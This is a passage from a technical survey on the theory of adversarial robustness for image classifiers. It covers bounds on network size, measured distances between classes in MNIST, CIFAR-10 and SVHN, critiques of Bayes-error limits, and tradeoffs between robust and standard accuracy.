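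One candidate is low intrinsic dimension. If the data lie on a smooth surface with $k$ dimensions inside the $d$-dimensional space, Li and colleagues construct robust networks whose size is exponential in roughly $k$ (up to a factor of $\log d$) instead of $d$. They also prove a lower bound of order

$$\left(G\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}.$$

The relief is limited because their attacker must stay on the surface, while a real attacker can also leave it. The lower bound is also of little use for MNIST because, with $d = 784$ and an intrinsic dimension of about 10, it exceeds 1 only for gaps below 0.11. Experiments on MNIST often allow $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.1 to 0.3, and a classifier can withstand these only if the gap is at least 0.2.

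Prach and Lampert also found evidence that model size is not the main obstacle at present. They trained networks with a limited Lipschitz constant that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly with guaranteed robustness, in one case at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, but did much worse on new images. The networks had enough capacity to fit the training data robustly, though perhaps not the whole distribution.

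### Fitting a finite sample robustly

Fitting $N$ training points is a much smaller task than classifying a whole distribution, and the number of parameters it requires is polynomial. A ReLU network can fit any $N$ distinct points with about $\sqrt N$ parameters, plus order $d$ for its connections to the input. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study how many parameters it needs to give the right label throughout a ball around every training point. The number depends on $\rho$, the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels. At $\rho = 1$, the closest balls from different classes touch.

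| Ratio $\rho$ | Parameters that are enough, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Up to $1/(5N\sqrt d)$ | $\sqrt N + d$, as without robustness |
| Up to $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | $N d^{1/4}\rho^{1/2} + d$, with an arbitrarily small error |
| Up to 1 | $N d^2 \rho^4 + d$ |

Robustness at small radii therefore requires no extra parameters, but for a data set the size of CIFAR-10 the ratio must be below $7 \times 10^{-8}$. At a ratio of one half, the lower bound is about two million parameters and the upper bound about 30 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

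The lower bound comes mainly from the width of the first layer, which must be at least about $\rho^2 d$ when $N$ is larger than $d$. The proof uses a dataset in which the origin has one label and the $d$ unit vectors along the axes have the other. If the first layer has $m < d$ neurons, there are at least $d - m$ orthogonal directions in which moving the input doesn't change the network's output. By an averaging argument, at least one of the unit vectors has a component of length at most $\sqrt{m/d}$ outside these directions. The robustness balls around that vector and the origin have radii that sum to $\rho$, so if $\rho$ is greater than $\sqrt{m/d}$, they contain two points that need different labels but produce the same output.

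When $\rho$ is small, much narrower networks suffice. In *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) prove that a network of width $k < d$ can robustly fit every such data set only if $\rho$ is at most of order $N^{-2/k}$. To keep this limit from shrinking as $N$ grows, a width of order $\log N$ is necessary and sufficient. The smallest constructions for ordinary fitting have constant width, so they lose robustness as the data set grows.

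### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function fitted to $n$ noisy examples. They assume that the inputs satisfy a form of concentration of measure (or are a mixture of distributions that do), that the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2 > 0$, and that the model has $p$ parameters of moderate size. With high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2 - \eta$ satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

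$$L \gtrsim \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A smooth fit therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, whereas $n$ are typically enough for some fit.

The idea is easiest to see when the labels are random signs. By concentration of measure, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant over most of the data, so it takes at least one of the values $+1$ and $-1$ on at most a fraction of about $e^{-d/L^2}$ of the inputs. The probability that one fixed function fits all $n$ random labels is therefore about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters behaves like a collection of roughly $e^p$ functions, so one of them can fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. This bound is essentially the best possible, since a sum of $n$ smooth bumps, one at each data point, fits any labels with $n(d+1)$ parameters.

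Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy rose sharply at around 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. The law predicts one to ten million parameters if the effective dimension is between 15 and 150. It predicts 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet, more than robust networks had at the time. They call these estimates highly speculative because they had to guess both the effective dimension and the noise level.

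The law has little bearing on classifiers with zero standard error, because they exist only if the labels are noiseless and the law requires noise. It limits models that fit their training data better than the noise allows, which means memorising random errors. It does not limit a model that stops at the noise level, or a simple rule like the threshold between the concentric spheres. The factor of $d$ also depends on the distribution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for arbitrary distributions, which leaves open the possibility that about $n$ parameters are enough for some data. Later work extends laws of this kind to common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

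### Stable networks that a fixed architecture excludes

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, describe the gap between existence and practice as a paradox: accurate and stable networks exist, but modern algorithms do not compute them. They fix the number of layers and neurons in advance. For many classification tasks and a large enough sample, they prove three statements that hold together with high probability:

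- Some network of the fixed size labels all the training and validation data correctly.
- For every network of that size, at least $q$ of these data points have misclassified points arbitrarily close to them, and changing two coordinates is enough to reach one.
- A network of another size is correct on all the data and in a small ball around each point.

They conclude that no training method, including adversarial training, can cure instability while the architecture stays fixed. But the second statement applies to every network of the given size, so the fixed architecture contains no stable network for training to find. A network that grows with the data could be stable.

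The theorem's bounds are also much weaker than the word "paradox" suggests. The theorem guarantees $q$ unstable points only if the sample has at least $C q^{3/2} W^{3/2}$ points, where $C$ is a constant and $W$ is the product of the layer widths, each increased by one. With $C = 1$ and a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, a billion data points guarantee about 10,000 unstable ones, or 0.001%. This guaranteed share shrinks as the sample grows, so the theorem is compatible with a robust error close to zero. The stable network is also stable only within a radius that shrinks like the inverse fourth power of the sample size. The classes in the theorem's tasks get closer together as the sample grows, so at any fixed radius the stable network may be no more robust than the others.

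## Are the classes in real data far enough apart?

A robust network can exist only if the classes are more than $2r$ apart, except perhaps for a small share of the data. Whether real classes meet this condition is the first point of disagreement. Nobody can observe the whole support of the class "cat", so researchers have to infer the gap between classes from finite collections of images.

### Distances between images

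Yang and colleagues searched four datasets for the images with different labels that were closest in $\ell_\infty$ distance. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes of ImageNet photographs). The researchers then repeated the search after giving every image a random label.

| Dataset | Usual radius $r$ | Critical distance $2r$ | Closest two training images | Closest test and training image | Closest two training images, random labels |
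|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the real labels, every distance is greater than the critical distance. The margin is narrowest for SVHN, where the distance is 1.5 times the critical one. The MNIST classes are far enough apart even at the larger radius of 0.3 that many experiments use, but not at 0.4.

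These figures leave out a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images: both copies of a picture labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and one very noisy image. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three pictures that occur twice with different labels, and two noisy ones. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between classes is zero, so no classifier can label even the unperturbed training set perfectly. But deleting three images restores the gap in SVHN, so the least possible robust error on that training set is at most 0.004%.

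### Why a sample overstates the gap

The smallest distance between sampled images of different classes is an upper bound on the distance between the classes' supports, because every image belongs to the support of its class. A larger sample can only lower this bound or leave it unchanged. Showing that a robust classifier with zero standard error exists requires a lower bound, which these measurements don't provide.

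In high dimensions, sampled points from different classes can be far apart even when the classes themselves touch. Suppose that inputs are uniform on the 3,072-dimensional unit cube and that the label depends only on whether the first coordinate is above one half. The classes touch at that boundary, so no classifier has a robust error below 6.2% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031. But among 50,000 random points, the closest two with different labels are typically about 0.92 apart, because two points are close in this norm only if they nearly agree in all 3,072 coordinates.

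The test with random labels shows the same problem in real images. Random labels carry no information, so no classifier can do better than guess on new images. But CIFAR-10 and MNIST still pass the test with them, because hardly any two images in these datasets are within $2r$ of each other, regardless of label. Passing with the real labels is therefore weak evidence of a gap between the classes. SVHN and Restricted ImageNet provide better evidence. They fail with random labels, so they do contain nearly identical images, and those images share a real label, apart from the handful that Yang and colleagues removed.

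None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.062 of a training image from another class. If more than 0.03% of all such images were that close, there would have been at least a 95% chance of finding one in a test set of this size. This limits how many new images come that close to the training set, but not how many come that close to images of another class that neither set contains.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about supports, while they measured samples. They argue that close pairs must be rare if they don't turn up in the test sets, and that high accuracy and robustness on those sets should therefore be possible. To support this, they trained networks on the test images as well, and these networks classified at least 99.9% of the test images correctly under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Ordinary architectures can evidently represent a robust labelling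 of these images. Concluding that some classifier is equally robust on all the images that could have been in the dataset requires assuming that the samples represent the supports, as Yang and colleagues state.

### Counting the pairs within an attacker's reach

The distance between the closest pair is a crude measure because a single odd image can determine it. The matching formula counts how many images an attacker can pair up. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated it for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. From each dataset, they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7 (cats and horses in CIFAR-10) and found the largest matching among the pairs at most $2r$ apart.

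For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the resulting lower bound on the robust error is zero at almost every radius up to 0.5, the radius at which an attacker can turn any image uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, the bound stays at zero up to a radius of about 0.2, more than six times the usual radius.

This calculation also favours the classifier, because the lowest robust error on a sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest on the distribution. A classifier chosen to suit the sample does at least as well on it as one fixed in advance. A positive result would therefore have been evidence of a limit, but a result of zero does not rule one out. Yang and colleagues searched 50,000 CIFAR-10 images across all ten classes and found a pair only 0.212 apart. That pair alone would make the bound positive from a radius of 0.106, about half the radius found in the smaller calculation.

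Which dataset has the wider gap between classes depends on the norm. With the $\ell_2$ norm, Bhagoji and colleagues found that an attacker needs a much larger budget to reduce accuracy to chance on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, and they infer that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. But in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the closest pairs from different classes are 0.212 apart for CIFAR-10 and 0.737 apart for MNIST. Part of the reason is that a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many pixel values as an MNIST image, which lengthens $\ell_2$ distances but not $\ell_\infty$ ones.

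### Localisation at higher resolutions

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are very small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied how classes behave as the number of pixels grows while the content stays the same. They shrank large photographs to several sizes in three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 pictures of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 pictures of dishes in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators produced each one.

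They first asked whether the classes are localised, as they must be if a robust classifier exists (apart from a class whose label covers most of the space). For each class they computed the principal components and enclosed all the images in a box aligned with them. The volume of the box is the product of its side lengths. With $n$ numbers per image, they define

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume})}{n},$$

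so the volume is $e^{-\lambda n}$ and a typical side has length $e^{-\lambda}$.

| Dataset | Class average, 32 × 32 | Class average, 96 × 96 | All classes together, 32 × 32 | All classes together, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 at the lowest resolution to 0.054 at the highest, and the volume falls from about $10^{-1067}$ to about $10^{-35000}$.

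These values make Shafahi and colleagues' inequality too weak to be useful. For a class in such a box, it is informative only if the attacker's mean squared change per number is more than about $\lambda/\pi$. For $\lambda = 0.80$ that is 0.25, equivalent to changing every number by 0.5, which is enough to turn every image uniformly grey. The attacks in the study needed mean squared changes of less than 0.001. At 96 × 96 pixels the bound is even less informative.

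A weakness of the measurement is that, in most directions, the width of the box depends on how Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues chose to alter the images. A box in $n$ dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than $n$ images, and at 96 × 96 pixels $n$ is 27,648. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, so they made about 100 altered copies of each image by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They present this as a numerical device, not as a way to sample the true class.

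Having barely more images than dimensions also biases the result. With 30,000 independent Gaussian samples, the estimate of $\lambda$ is too large by about 0.03 at 32 × 32 pixels and by about 0.39 at 96 × 96, whatever the true covariance. This bias would account for roughly a sixth of the rise in VegSeed if its images were independent, but they are far from independent because they are copies of the same 300 pictures.

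A larger problem is that volume mostly reflects how similar neighbouring pixels are. If we replaced every pixel with a block of identical pixels, each class would have zero volume and $\lambda$ would be infinite, yet robustness relative to the size of the image would not change. In the table, too, all the classes of a dataset together fit into a box almost as thin as the box for a single class, so we can learn little about the space between classes from how thin their boxes are. Robustness also requires separation, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images.

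The study shows that the best-known inevitability theorem for perfect classifiers gives no information about these images, but it doesn't determine whether the classes are far enough apart.

### Larger images were easier to attack

Since the theorem did not apply, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested trained networks. They used four network designs, each with ordinary training or one of three defences (adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising), at four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, for a total of 192 networks across the three datasets. For each network, they looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled it on each correctly classified image, then recorded the mean squared change per number that was enough for 90% of those images. The table gives this threshold and the corresponding $\ell_2$ length for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions.

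| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | $\ell_2$ length, 64 × 64 | $\ell_2$ length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | $6.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | $7.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The necessary change per number in the image fell by factors of about 15, 6 and 23, but its total $\ell_2$ length rose because the larger images have 39 times as many numbers. The change per number is the fairer comparison, since it stays the same when an image is merely enlarged. By that measure, the networks for larger images were clearly more fragile. One of the four designs followed the same trend even though it resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, so a growing network input cannot be the whole cause.

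The data do not make this decline inevitable, because a classifier for the larger images could average each one down to 64 × 64 pixels and apply a network trained at that size. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would keep roughly the higher threshold of the small images. It would lose some standard accuracy, since networks for small images were typically less accurate. The networks for large images seem to have gained accuracy from fine detail that an attacker can easily alter, much like the weak features described by Tsipras and colleagues. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks caused the decline.

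They also considered an attacker who wants one particular wrong label. Averaged over target labels, this attack required 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack. They prove that, in any dimension, if every label covers at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, the extra $\ell_2$ distance needed to reach a particular label is at most about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$, or 0.86 for a share of one tenth. Like the theorem it extends, this one assumes a bounded density, so it is equally uninformative about these images.

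### Evidence that classes overlap

Zhang and Sun (2024) make the most direct claim that real classes are too close together, in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They calculate that no classifier can exceed a robust accuracy of 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255. Training methods that come with a proof of robustness had improved only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and Zhang and Sun suggest that such a limit explains the slow progress.

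Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the density of each class by placing a small bump of probability around every training image and adding up the bumps.
2. Blur these densities with uniform noise over the attacker's permitted perturbations.
3. Add up the Bayes error of the blurred classes and the probability of all blurred inputs that lie too close to the boundary between them.

On Moons, an artificial dataset of two overlapping crescents, the Bayes error is 8.54% before blurring and 9.24% after blurring at a radius of 0.15. The third step raises the total to 14.28%, which limits accuracy to 85.72%. A network trained for provable robustness reached 84.24%. For Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.1, the total is 25%. Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes errors of the two image datasets at only 3.1% to 5.2%, so nearly all of the supposed limit comes from the blurring and the boundary.

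The second step is sound. An attacker may add random noise, so the Bayes error of the blurred data is a lower limit on the robust error of every classifier. The third step is unsound because it requires robustness to a further perturbation of size $r$ on inputs that the noise has already moved by up to $r$.

In a two-point example, half of the data is at 0 with label A and the other half is at $2.5r$ with label B. The points are more than $2r$ apart, so a threshold halfway between them has zero standard error and zero robust error. Blurring spreads A over the interval from $-r$ to $r$ and B over the interval from $1.5r$ to $3.5r$. The formula then counts the quarter of each blurred class that lies within $r$ of the other as unavoidable error, which gives 25%. So 67.49% is not a valid upper limit, even if the estimated densities are exactly right.

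The densities are doubtful too. With 3,072 dimensions and a few thousand images per class, the overlap between estimated classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. At a radius of 2/255 the critical distance is 0.016, and the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are thirteen times as far apart. The overlap thus comes from the model of the density, not from any images that nearly coincide. Results from trained networks are also hard to reconcile with the limit. The 71% accuracy under attack that Frank cites for CIFAR-10 is already higher, and benchmarks of this kind normally use the larger radius of 8/255. (An attack can miss adversarial examples, so this comparison is suggestive and not a proof.)

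*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) studies a weaker requirement that lets a small share of the points around an input get a different label. The best classifier then gives each input the most common label in its surroundings, and the limit on accuracy rises with the share of exceptions allowed. A small region of another class near an input no longer makes an error there unavoidable. The paper calculates the limit for full robustness in the same way as before, so its comparison of the two limits has the same flaw.

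Label noise is a stronger argument for overlap between classes. Zhang and Sun point to CIFAR-10H, for which many people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed on more than a third of them. One careless answer is enough to count as disagreement, but some images really are ambiguous at 32 × 32 pixels. Zhang and Sun show a picture that looks like a cat but could equally be a dog seen from behind. If the same pixels can come from either animal, zero standard error is impossible even without an attacker.

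The effect of ambiguous images on accuracy depends on how they are spread over the data. A few in a thousand make an error of exactly zero impossible but hardly reduce accuracy. The duplicates in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are noise of this kind, and they affect a few images in a hundred thousand. Accuracy would fall much more if ambiguous images lay within $2r$ of a large part of both classes, but the measured distances give no evidence that they do.

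### Reshaping the data changes the gap

The distance between classes also depends on how a dataset encodes its images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that a transformation leaves the Bayes error unchanged if it never maps two inputs to the same point, because a classifier can undo it before choosing a label. But the robust error can change greatly, because the transformation alters the distances between inputs while the attacker's radius stays fixed.

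Their example uses the cube with uniform inputs, whose label depends on whether the first coordinate is above one half. The Bayes classifier has zero standard error and a robust error of $2r$ under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A one-to-one rearrangement of the cube's points can keep the inputs uniform but make the label depend on whether the sum of all $d$ coordinates is above $d/2$. The Bayes classifier still has zero standard error, but an attacker can shift the sum by about $dr$, and the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{d/12}$. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $r = 0.031$, the rearrangement raises the Bayes classifier's robust error from 6.2% to more than 99%, compared with 50% for a classifier that always gives the same label.

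Ding and colleagues suspected that something similar separates MNIST from CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks do almost equally well on both, but adversarially trained networks reached 89.3% under attack on MNIST at radius 0.3 and only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CIFAR-10 values, unlike those in MNIST, are spread over the whole range. So they blurred MNIST images slightly to make them less black and white, and changed every value $x$ in CIFAR-10 images to

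$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

At $p = 2$ the image is unchanged, and larger values of $p$ push each pixel value $x$ towards 0 or 1. At $p = 4$, for example, values of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.28 and 0.72, more than twice as far apart. People still recognise the images, and ordinarily trained networks were about equally accurate on every version. But the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks differed greatly between versions, even though Ding and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same version. Brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images by gamma correction also changed robust accuracy.

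Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 is the extreme case. Any two different images are then 1 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so an attacker with a radius below 0.5 cannot turn them into the same image. On MNIST rounded this way, Ding and colleagues trained a network with 97.65% standard accuracy and a proven robust error of at most 3.00%. On the original images, the same method could only prove a bound of 37.70%. Unlike the milder transformations, rounding can make different images identical and so raise the Bayes error, but digits lose very little.

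A defender can't lower the least possible robust error by transforming images after the attacker has perturbed them, because the transformation is then just the first step of the classifier. In the experiments, the attacker perturbs images that have already been transformed. The results imply that a gap measured on one version of a dataset may not hold for the same pictures under different lighting or camera settings. Ding and colleagues also examined whether the distance between classes or the volume that an attacker can reach explains the differences they found, but came to no definite answer.

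### Does the true label stay the same within the radius?

All of these measurements use the original image's label as the correct label for the perturbed image. This is reasonable only if the perturbation doesn't change what the image shows, and a gap between the classes in a dataset doesn't guarantee that. A photograph of a cat may be close to pictures that people would call something else but that no dataset contains.

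Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. An ordinary attack changes a network's prediction while the content stays the same. They instead made small changes that altered the content, according to human labellers, but left the prediction the same. Some of the networks they fooled had been correctly proven to keep the same prediction under changes of that size, and they were wrong because their prediction stayed the same when the content changed. Training against ordinary attacks made networks worse at detecting such changes.

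An attacker with an $\ell_2$ radius of 3.8 can turn fourteen black pixels of an MNIST image completely white, enough for a short stroke that could make a 1 look like a 7. A classifier with zero robust error at that radius would have to give the image the same label with or without the stroke. Bhagoji and colleagues could not get robust training to converge on 3s and 7s beyond this radius.

The error-region definition avoids this problem by using each nearby point's own true label. Zhang and Sun applied it by sampling points around each input, and the accuracy of their robustly trained networks dropped from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.78% to 41.66% on Fashion-MNIST. On Moons it dropped from 84.24% to practically zero, because the crescents overlap and almost every neighbourhood contains both labels. The definition is very strict for noisy data, since one nearby point with the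 other label is enough to count an input as a failure.

Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the required robustness radius should adapt to the distribution around each input instead of being the same for all inputs, so that a classifier need not give the same label beyond the point where the true label changes. They use this idea to add artificial training points and prove that, when inputs determine their labels, the nearest-neighbour rule still approaches zero standard error with these points included.

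Suppose the radius at each data point is less than half the distance to the nearest other class. The classifier that picks the nearest support then gives every perturbed point its original label, for the same reason as with a fixed radius. Zero standard error and zero robust error are therefore compatible whenever the supports do not meet, however narrow the gap. In the island example, the points on the island would have to withstand perturbations of up to about 0.045, and most points in class A would have to withstand much larger ones.

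The proposal's weakness is that real attackers do not adapt their radius to the data. An attacker who can move every input by 0.2 can still push points near the island onto it. Whether that counts as an attack or a real change of class depends on what the island represents, which distances between images cannot show.

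## How much standard accuracy robustness costs when the classes are too close

When classes lie closer together than $2r$, reaching the lowest robust error may require giving up some standard accuracy. The excess standard error, a classifier's standard error minus the Bayes error, measures this loss. How the loss grows with the radius $r$ depends heavily on how the labels behave near the boundary between the classes.

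### Ties between the best robust classifiers

A Bayes classifier gives each point its more likely label. This method fails to minimize the robust error, because the label at one point affects the robust error at every input within $r$ of it. Frank cites several proofs that some classifier nonetheless always attains the lowest possible robust error. Morris and Murray (2024) note in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that the mathematics is simpler if perturbations must be strictly smaller than $r$. If perturbations of size $r$ are allowed, even defining the robust error takes some care.

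Several classifiers can minimize the robust error and still differ in standard error, as the thresholds between $-0.2$ and $0.2$ did in an earlier example. Frank calls two such classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if we can arbitrarily relabel the region where they disagree without changing the robust error. The thresholds in that example are not equivalent in this sense.

Classifiers with the same robust error can have different standard errors. In Frank's example with a middle class on $[-1/4, 1/4]$, which holds a tenth of the data, an attacker with radius 0.2 can push every middle input out of the interval $[-0.05, 0.05]$ but cannot push any outer input into it. The labels in that interval therefore don't affect the robust error, but assigning the interval to the middle class lowers the standard error from 10% to 8%.

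Ties also matter for training, which minimises a smooth substitute for the error rate. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves, under an assumption about the distribution, that minimising a convex substitute under attack always leads to the lowest robust error if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. In the threshold example, uniqueness fails at every positive radius, so training has no such guarantee there.

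The sharp limit on the attacker, who can move an input by up to $r$ without penalty but no further, makes these ties possible. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) replaces this limit with a penalty that grows with distance, such as $(\text{distance}/r)^p$ with $p > 1$. For two classes with densities and connected supports, the paper proves that the best robust classifier is then unique unless the attacker's best strategy is to merge the classes completely. As $p$ grows, the penalty approaches the sharp limit, where uniqueness can fail.

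### An example without ties

When the best robust classifier is essentially unique, we cannot avoid the loss of standard accuracy by choosing another that is equally robust. Frank shows that the best robust classifier is essentially unique at every perturbation radius for certain pairs of Gaussian classes with the same mean. Suppose both classes have mean 0 and are equally frequent, with standard deviation 1 for the positive class and 2 for the negative class. The Bayes classifier labels a point positive if it is within 1.36 of zero.

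The best robust classifier answers "positive" on a wider interval from $-b$ to $b$. If we move the edge $b$ outwards slightly, we protect more positive inputs near $b - r$ and expose more negative inputs near $b + r$. At the best edge these effects cancel, so

$$p_1(b-r) = p_0(b+r),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the densities of the two classes, weighted by their frequencies. Solving for $b$ gives the following errors.

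| Radius $r$ | Best edge $b$ | Standard error | Least robust error | Robust error of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 33.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 34.1% | 36.9% | 37.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.72 | 34.8% | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| 0.4 | 2.13 | 37.3% | 43.9% | 47.9% |

The excess standard error is 0.23 percentage points at radius 0.1, 0.91 at radius 0.2 and 3.4 at radius 0.4, so it roughly quadruples when the radius doubles. The lowest achievable robust error rises much faster at first, by 3.0 points at radius 0.1, and grows roughly in proportion to the radius. At small radii, then, most of the added error comes from the attack, whichever classifier we choose. Switching from the Bayes classifier to the best robust one raises standard error only slightly and lowers robust error by a similarly small amount.

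### How far the boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a general result of this kind for two classes in any number of dimensions. They allow every possible classifier, so the limited capacity of a network plays no role. Their assumptions concern the two class densities, again weighted by frequency:

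- The densities are continuous, and near the Bayes boundary they change at a bounded rate.
- Data can occur everywhere, so the two densities are never both zero.
- Near the Bayes boundary, the lead of the more likely class grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

Within any bounded region, the best robust classifier then stays close to the Bayes classifier. The Hausdorff distance between their positive regions (the furthest that any point of either one lies from the other) is at most of order $r$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most of order $\sqrt r$ if it has corners. Morris and Murray had already proved that this distance shrinks to zero with the radius, but the earlier rate was only $r^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions. For $r = 0.01$ and $d = 10$, that is 0.68, which is too large to be a useful bound.

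To see why the boundary moves at all, we can write the robust error as Morris and Murray do:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + r \times \text{perimeter}.$$

The second term is the boundary error from the TRADES identity. As $r$ shrinks, this error divided by $r$ approaches the length of the decision boundary (or its area, in higher dimensions), weighted by the density of the data. An attacker therefore acts like a penalty on boundary length, which the best robust classifier reduces by shrinking and rounding its regions.

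Morris and colleagues use a simplified model to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose the Bayes region is a disc of radius 1, the lead of the likelier class at each point equals the distance to the boundary, and each unit of boundary length adds a penalty of $r$. Shrinking the disc's radius by $t$ adds about $\pi t^2$ to the standard error and reduces the boundary penalty by $2\pi r t$, so the best choice is $t = r$.

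A right-angled corner moves much further. Replacing the tip with an arc of radius $s$ reduces the error due to adversarial perturbations by about $0.43\,rs$ and adds only about $0.019\,s^3$ to the standard error, because the tip is small and the label there is nearly random. The best radius is about $2.7\sqrt r$. At $r = 0.01$, the tip moves inward by about 0.11, while the edge of the disc moves inward by 0.01. These examples suggest that the orders $r$ and $\sqrt r$ are the best possible.

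### The proof by removing a ball

To prove the bounds, Morris and colleagues suppose that the robust classifier's positive region extends a distance $D$ into the region where "negative" is more likely. They take a ball of radius $s$ there and change the classifier's label to "negative" on the ball and a layer of thickness $r$ around it. Every negative input in the ball is then safe from attack, because the classifier labels everything within $r$ of it "negative". The positive inputs that become open to attack all lie within $2r$ of the ball.

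Next, they compare the gain with the loss. Shrinking the larger ball, of radius $s + 2r$, to the size of the original one carries the newly exposed positive inputs to places where negative inputs have just become safe. The densities change by at most order $r$ along the way, and the volumes change by a factor of $(1 + 2r/s)^d$, which is about $1 + 2rd/s$ when $r$ is small. The relabelling therefore lowers the robust error if the negative class leads throughout the ball by more than order

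$$r + \frac{rd}{s}.$$

By assumption, the lead is at least of order $D$ in a suitably chosen ball. No relabelling can improve the best robust classifier, so $D$ is at most of order $r + rd/s$.

The shape of the boundary determines how large the ball can be. If the boundary may have corners, the ball has to fit between the furthest point and the Bayes boundary, so Morris and colleagues choose $s = D/2$. The inequality then implies that $D$ is at most of order $\sqrt{rd}$. If the boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed size fits next to it however small $D$ is, so $D$ is at most of order $rd$. The dimension affects the constant but not the power of $r$.

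Given a finite sample, one can look for the labelling of its points that has the least robust error on the sample. Morris and colleagues prove that the same distances hold with high probability if the data fill a bounded region in which both labels can occur everywhere and the sample is large enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, slightly more than $r^{-2d}$ examples are enough for a smooth boundary and $r^{-3d/2}$ for one with corners, where the target is less precise. At $r = 0.1$ in ten dimensions, these numbers are $10^{20}$ and $10^{15}$. Morris and colleagues hoped for about $r^{-d}$, or $10^{10}$, in the smooth case and attribute the difference to their method of proof.

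### From distance to error

These bounds limit a distance, which Morris and colleagues call geometric accuracy, rather than an error rate, so moving the boundary by $\sqrt r$ does not necessarily reduce accuracy by $\sqrt r$.

For a smooth boundary, the following calculation, which is not theirs, shows that the excess standard error in a bounded region is at most of order $r^2$. A small Hausdorff distance alone would not be enough, because it permits small holes deep inside the positive region. But the proof excludes such holes, since it shows that labels change only within a distance of order $r$ from the Bayes boundary. This strip has a volume of order $r$. The two densities are equal on the boundary and change at a bounded rate, so they differ by at most order $r$ anywhere in the strip. Therefore,

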